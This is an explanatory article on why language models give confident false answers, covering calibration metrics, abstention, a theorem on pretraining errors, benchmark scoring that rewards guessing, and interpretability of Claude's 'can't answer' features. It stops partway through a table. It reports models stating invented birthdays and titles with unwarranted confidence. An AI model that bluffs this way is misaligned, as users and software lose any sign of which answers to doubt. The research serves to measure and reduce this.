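# Confident hallucination and the missing warning for users and software

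## Confident hallucination and how a warning is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of this text is false or invented, and researchers call such statements hallucinations. A hallucination is confident when the model gives it without any sign of doubt. It has the same tone as a true statement, and any software that takes the answer as input receives it in the same form as a true one.

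In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered that Kalai had completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Kalai's dissertation is from 2001 and is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) prints this answer next to those of two other models, all three given without a web search. DeepSeek gave another title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007.

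A reader could catch the error in ChatGPT's answer only by already knowing the correct answer or looking it up. The university is right, the year is off by one, and the title belongs to the right field and sounds like a dissertation. If anything, the precision is reassuring, since an exact title with a date looks like a library record. The three answers look suspicious side by side, because at most one of them could be true, but a person who asks one chatbot once sees only one of them.

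### Which errors count as hallucinations

A wrong answer is one that does not match the facts. ChatGPT's reply was a confident wrong answer. It would have been a hedged wrong answer if it had read "I'm not certain, but it may have been 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning'". The title would still have been false, but the reader would have had a reason to check it.

Researchers disagree about whether the hedged version is a hallucination. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define hallucination as content that is factually incorrect or has no basis in the supplied context. The hedged title counts under this definition because tone is not a criterion. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident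 errors and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Kalai's group has moved towards this narrower definition. The 2025 paper mostly uses the phrase "plausible falsehoods", while the version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses "confident, plausible falsehoods". OpenAI's blog post announcing the first paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses both definitions. It defines a hallucination as an untrue answer that a model generates confidently, but later equates a model's hallucination rate with its error rate.

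Researchers often use the term "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

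The definition of hallucination changes what an experiment appears to show. Kim and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions and repeated each question in many paraphrases and settings. If a model got a question wrong at first but right under some rewording, they called the error a semantic illusion. If it never got the question right and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. If it never got the question right but expressed doubt at least once, they classified the question as expressed uncertainty and did not count it as a hallucination.

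When every instruction asked for an answer only, 36% of the missed questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to reply "I don't know" changed those figures to 4% and 32%. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. So a good part of the persistent confident error in these models depended on whether the prompt allowed them to express doubt. The drop in confabulations somewhat overstates the improvement a user would see, because one doubtful reply among all the variants was enough to reclassify a question, and an ordinary user sees only one reply.

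The same study tested seven hallucination detectors based on uncertainty estimates. Under the answer-only instructions, the detectors' average score was highest for questions classed as expressed uncertainty, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore score well by flagging cases where the model can already express its own doubt. The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained when the model was invited to say "I don't know".

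### Where a warning could come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In post-training, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant, often with fewer hallucinations as one of the aims. The finished model still works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and moves on. If $q_1$ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, $q_2$ that of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on, then the probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is their product:

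$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

A product like this shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. For four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is 0.66 and the root is 0.9. ChatGPT's invented title had such a number too, but it measured how likely that wording was as a reply to the question, not how likely it was that Kalai wrote a dissertation with that title.

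A warning can appear in the words of the answer, as a hedge or a figure such as "80% sure". This is called stated confidence, and it matters most in practice because users and downstream programs see only the generated text (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

The model's internals can also provide a warning. Token probabilities are one measure of the model's internal confidence, and researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to extract other measures from the network's activity. Asking the same question repeatedly gives a rough estimate of this confidence without access to the internals. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation. Each answer sounded certain, but the disagreement among them was a sign of uncertainty.

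A warning can also come from outside the model, when a search engine, a database, a second model or a person compares the claim with something the first model did not produce. Kang and colleagues say an advantage of internal measures is that they need no such resources. Without an outside check, however, neither the model's words nor its probabilities will reveal a false title that it repeats every time with high probability.

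A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 publicly available models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the probability the model had given to the option it chose. Averages for whole tasks and models correlated moderately, at 0.48 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none). Across individual answers, where a warning has to work, the average correlation was 0.135. Part of the problem is that the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell one answer from another.

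Yona and colleagues use the term "faithful uncertainty" for stated confidence that matches the model's internal confidence in a particular answer. This is a weaker property than correctness. A model that has high internal confidence in a false title and states it confidently is faithful, but it still misleads the reader.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model does give a confidence score with every answer. Calibration is how closely those scores match how often the model is right. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other.

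The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ of each answer, sets $y_i$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

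$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives five of its answers 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 30%, and two of those are right. In each group, confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 30%, each right answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one adds 0.09. The total is 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21. The one wrong answer at 90% accounts for about 39% of the total.

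The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

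Now suppose the same model gives the same ten answers but attaches 60% confidence to each. Six are right, so its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero. But users can't tell from the confidence which answers are wrong. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use a constant 60% to make this point. Verbal hedges have the same problem, because if a model hedges every sentence, the reader can't tell which ones to doubt. Counting only confident errors as hallucinations is weak for the same reason, since a model could bring its count down to zero by adding "I may be wrong" to everything.

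| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 30% on five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on five, 95% on five | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The model that always reports 60% confidence scores better on ECE than the model that separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. The Brier score reverses that ranking because it reflects both calibration and separation. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, treats the Brier score as a comprehensive measure because it splits into uncertainty, calibration and resolution. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for any model that gets six in ten answers right. Miscalibration adds 0.01 to the first model's score, and resolution, the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall 60%, subtracts 0.04. Both terms are zero for the constant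 model.

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. The model ranks its answers the same way but inflates its stated confidence to 99% and 95%. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays at 0.71. But a person who reads "95% sure" on an answer from a group that is right 40% of the time has received no warning. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, while Yona and colleagues want researchers to put discrimination first.

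Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on who receives the confidence score. A company with a log of checked answers can discover that answers marked 95% are right only 40% of the time, and correct for it. But if every answer is marked 60%, no correction can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Discrimination therefore matters more for software with such a log. Someone reading a single answer in a chat window has no log, so they need the score to match how often answers with that score are right.

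### Abstention and coverage

A model can also act on its doubt by abstaining, that is, by declining to answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, use the word broadly. For them it includes refusing a harmful request, and they count "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention. For factual questions the core case is "I don't know". Two figures then describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and accuracy on attempted questions is the share of those answers that are right:

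$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{attempted accuracy} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

The simplest way to abstain is to withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the first model in the table answers five of its ten questions and gets four right. Coverage falls from 100% to 50%, and attempted accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The user loses two right answers along with three wrong ones, and still receives the confident error. For the model whose confidence is always 60%, any cut-off keeps or removes all ten answers. The benefit of abstention therefore depends on discrimination, which Yona and colleagues argue is too weak in current models to remove errors without losing many right answers.

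Neither coverage, the share of questions a model answers, nor accuracy on those answers is enough alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first makes far fewer errors (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison settles which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%. Any single score over all questions also has to decide how to count abstentions. Plain accuracy counts them as wrong answers, which rewards guessing, while a plain error count treats them as right answers, so even withholding answers at random improves the score. Zhang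 and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage.

Published results seldom allow that. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Coverage is 99% for the older model and 48% for the newer one, and attempted accuracy is 24% and 46%, respectively.

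That looks like good discrimination. If o4-mini had withheld half its answers at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 12%, but gpt-5-thinking-mini's share was only two points lower than o4-mini's. The same three percentages could also result if gpt-5-thinking-mini knew much more than o4-mini and withheld some of its right answers. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini would have given to the questions it declined.

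## Why a model guesses a birthday instead of saying it does not know

The preprint that recorded ChatGPT's invented title for Adam Kalai's dissertation opens with a simpler question, the date of his birthday. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues put this question to DeepSeek-V3, an openly available chatbot model, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three separate attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

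The prompt allowed the model not to answer, but it gave a date every time. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues first prove that pretraining leaves a model prone to producing wrong dates. They then argue, from the way the field scores its tests, that developers have little reason to replace those dates with "I don't know" after pretraining.

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and it may include many people admitting that they don't know something. In their analysis, a pretrained model will still make certain kinds of error. Some programs avoid these errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that recites its training documents at random. But pretraining aims to produce a good model of language in general, and both of these programs are poor ones.

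The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem, "Is it valid?". Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Then build a quiz. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz items that this procedure gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. The theorem is:

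$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 appears in both ways of getting a quiz item wrong. If the procedure labels an error as valid, the model gave that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. The procedure can also label valid texts as errors because their probabilities are too low. If those texts make up 10% of real text, they are 5% of the quiz. A model that fits real text well also puts about 10% of its probability on texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, since there are $|V|$ of them with at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest must fall on errors.

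The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the procedure labels them all as errors. It gets the invalid half of the quiz right and the valid half wrong, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.5. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

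The theorem's bound is weak when either of its two correction terms is large. The first, $|V|/|E|$, is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. For a birthday it is 2/364 if "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer. For a true-or-false question, with one right and one wrong answer, it is 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

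The other term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. It is a weak form of miscalibration in the probabilities of whole texts, not in stated confidence. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because $\delta$ is the slope of the training loss when all the above-cut-off probabilities are scaled by the same factor. As long as $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling them up or down would improve the fit.

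A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem permits this because the program puts all its probability on one text that real writers produce only occasionally, which makes its $\delta$ close to 1.

### Facts that appear only once

A model therefore makes errors wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Pretrained models rarely misspell because spelling has patterns they can learn, but nothing in a person's name predicts a birthday. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts as answers drawn at random, independently for each question. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with either its answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. If ten training examples give one person's birthday five times, another's three times,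 and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on such data satisfies:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday.

The errors in the proof fall on facts that the model has never seen, not on facts that it saw once and forgot. The proof uses the facts seen only once to estimate how often unseen ones will come up, by a method due to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. In the example above, about 20% of further birthday questions would concern people who are missing from the data. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, which contains the full proof, Kalai and colleagues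 point out that a model learns nothing in training about the answers to unseen questions, so those answers can be treated as if they were picked at random after training. They also describe a model that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains on the others as often as real text does, and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

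Both versions of the paper give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum approaches 20% only as the training data becomes very large. With $\delta$ at zero, the correction terms lower it to about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The theorem also assumes that people ask about the same things, equally often, as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it does not hold.

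The bound doesn't imply that a model will make errors on capitals, because nearly every capital appears many times in the training text. The singleton rate is zero, so the formula gives a negative minimum error rate, which has no effect because an error rate can't be below zero. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, which also appears many times. This doesn't prove that a model will get capitals right, though in practice models rarely get them wrong.

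Some well-known hallucinations don't fit the singleton result. Most publications are mentioned repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They explain miscounted letters in the same way, because models process text as tokens, not letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The wrong dissertation titles may belong with these cases more than with the birthdays.

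More importantly, the theorem is about pretrained models. It guarantees errors only while $\delta$ is small, and post-training doesn't have to keep it small. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should say "I don't know" far more often than the text it learned from. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training when it produced the three birthdays. Pretraining can explain why it had plausible dates to draw on, but not why it was still guessing after post-training.

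### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 2.7 points and gives about 997 wrong dates, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of scoring, because whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, at least one answer has some chance of being right. They compare this to an exam on which a student loses nothing by bluffing.

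An error penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is the confidence at which answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected score. The table gives $t$ for the four penalties used in the *Nature* experiment, and the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence.

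| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Answering when 60% sure | Answering when 80% sure | Answering when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This only shifts and rescales the scores.

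Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams and in statistics. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, because no single penalty suits every use. An invented weight limit for a lift could do far more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. If the question leaves out the scoring, which is called a closed rubric, a model has to guess how much an error matters.

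They also want the rubric in the tests that developers already use, because special hallucination tests get little attention. They examined ten evaluations from four widely followed leaderboards, mostly as these stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even WildBench probably rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" may well count as an unhelpful reply, which gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

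Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the larger collections behind the leaderboards contain some tests that reward abstention. AA-Omniscience, a newer test covered in a later section, penalises wrong answers. But some test-makers discourage abstention. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a set of short factual questions that Google revised from an earlier OpenAI test. The prompt calls it "a guessing game" and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. This open rubric, with $L$ = 0, has the advantage of measuring knowledge separately from willingness to answer.

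The claim that scoring leads models to guess is the least certain part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for headline scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, which favours models that guess. This is plausible, but they didn't train two models under different scoring rules and compare how often each one guessed. Experiments that change the reward in training, discussed later, provide more direct evidence.

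### What an accuracy score hides

Their own experiment tests the narrower question of whether a developer who looks only at the score would adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, OpenAI's original set of 4,326 short questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The questions are hard by design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

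In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the questions to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The researchers tested a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

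In the table, the first number in each cell is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, $L$ = 0 | Closed rubric, $L$ = 1 | Open rubric, $L$ = 0 | Open rubric, $L$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
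| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. GPT-5 drops from 0.49 to 0.42. At $L$ = 1 the closed-rubric score is right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from 44% to 14% and raised abstentions from 7% to 44%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would show the 7-point drop in right answers but not the 30-point drop in wrong ones.

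With an open rubric, the check helps in every case. For GPT-5 at $L$ = 1, it raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30. But these results are weaker evidence for the open rubric itself than they seem. At $L$ = 1 the check also helps under a closed rubric, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. At $L$ = 0 abstaining can't raise the score, so the "check" is a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers, and it is no surprise that this does no harm. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt does have an effect of its own. At $L$ = 1 without the check, it raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

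The open rubric also helps to show that the newer of OpenAI's two small models knew only slightly more than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and that most of the answers it withheld were wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested both models again, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. With no rubric, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the other 63.2%. When the prompt told it always to guess, it answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Answering another 62% of the questions therefore raised its share of right answers by only about 6 percentage points. That is a success rate of roughly 9% on the added questions, compared with 43% on those it had chosen to answer. Its answers may have changed somewhat between the two runs, but hardly enough to alter these conclusions.

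The results are much worse at the higher penalties, $L$ = 3 and $L$ = 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, which is lower than a program that abstained on every question would have scored. The prompt for $L$ = 3 begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer.

The score, right answers minus $L$ times wrong answers, is negative exactly when accuracy on attempted questions is below $t$. So the negative scores mean that when the prompt asked for answers only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of the answers were right, and when it asked for 90%, fewer than 90% were. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough to meet it.

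### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Outside a test, people seldom say how sure they want a chatbot to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the penalty for errors, are closer to real use. A model that behaved perfectly under every stated penalty would still need a sensible default when someone just asks for a birthday. They suggest that closed-rubric tests could use penalties suited to the context, and so measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They add that assessing different harms is difficult.

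A company that builds a product on a language model can write the threshold into every prompt, though, so it matters whether the model follows it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a prompt, which requires no retraining, in *I-CALM*. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence with its answer and sets payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than "I don't know" when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, which means when $p$ is above 70%.

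A model can look careful just by refusing a lot, so Zong and colleagues add a second stage in which the model must give its best guess on every question where it abstained. This shows what share of its wrong answers the model withheld, and what share of its right ones. Abstention quality is the first share minus the second. It is 1 if the model withholds exactly its wrong answers, and 0 if abstaining is unrelated to being wrong.

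Their main test was PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. These are the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Method | Share of questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Wrong answers caught | Right answers kept | Abstention quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Request to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
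| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |

On GPT-5 mini, the I-CALM prompt did much better than the bare question but slightly worse than ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top. It did better than this ranking method on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. Zong and colleagues report that its abstention quality, averaged over the three models, was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions. I-CALM also made GPT-5 mini's stated confidence more accurate, reducing the calibration error over all questions from 0.17 to 0.10.

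None of this shows that GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs. About 64% of the answers it gave under I-CALM were right, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining. Under the announced payoffs, its responses averaged about 0.34 points per question, while abstaining every time would have earned 0.40. Simply asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without mentioning payoffs, would have earned about 0.45. With that request, the model gave up more than half of the right answers, which Zong and colleagues count as excessive abstention, even though it was the better policy under their payoffs.

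A prompt can make a model abstain more without making it apply the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects. Its main tests used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), each at three stages of post-training. The resulting twelve versions answered short factual questions under the rubric wording from the *Nature* experiment, with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

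At a stated threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues saw when they invited small models to say "I don't know". A high abstention rate under an open rubric may therefore be a response to the wording.

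Moon also looked for choices that a model following the rule could not make. If a model's confidence in its answer is 80%, it should answer at a threshold of 75% and decline at 90%, never the reverse. Under the original wording, the share of questions with such a reversal somewhere among five thresholds ranged from 1% to 40% across versions. The test couldn't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed the model's confidence.

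Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold once they knew how likely they were to be right. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. The scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually, but even a fairly gradual response would have scored about 0.22. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

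These are small models, and the four in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. The rule had the same wording at 50%, 75% and 90% in that experiment, so format can't explain the increase. Evidence on other large models is mixed. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

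Training on the rule did not reliably solve the problem either. Moon fine-tuned one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when the prompt asked for a reply of a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request again made it answer nearly all of them. In a single run, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored better than constant abstention at 75%, a threshold it had not been trained on.

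The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Moon had each of the twelve versions answer every question, asked it separately whether the answer was correct, and converted its reply into a probability using questions with known answers. Ordinary software then applied the threshold to that probability. This let through 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so raising the threshold did reduce how many answers the user saw. At 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line. At 75%, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

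It also depended on having similar questions whose answers had already been checked. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the software let through 29% of the answers at the 75% threshold. Too many of those were wrong, so it scored below a program that never answers.

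## What happens inside a model when it answers instead of abstaining

Chatbots decline some questions even when nobody mentions a penalty or a threshold. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They also asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model arrived at each reply.

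A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each building on the results of earlier ones. The units in these layers are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Claude, using 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or basketball. For each prompt, the researchers mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others as the network predicted the next word. The map describes the imitating network, so they checked it by changing the strength of the same features in Claude itself.

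### How a familiar name overrides "can't answer"

In the Batkin prompt, features related to sport pushed Claude towards naming a sport. A group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed more strongly towards the apology. This group gets direct input from features that respond to almost any prompt in chat format, so it seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further, and they also seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

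When the researchers gave Claude the bare phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the chat format, it continued with pickleball. Claude still has this tendency to guess from pretraining, but in a chat the "can't answer" features suppress it.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, other features, which the researchers labelled "known entity" and "known answer", become active. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

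Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known answer" features as Jordan's, though more weakly. That was apparently enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though Claude could not name a paper by Karpathy. Once Claude was answering, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a researcher in that field. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, none of the "known answer" features were active and Claude declined to answer.

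The researchers then changed the features to see whether the replies would follow.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
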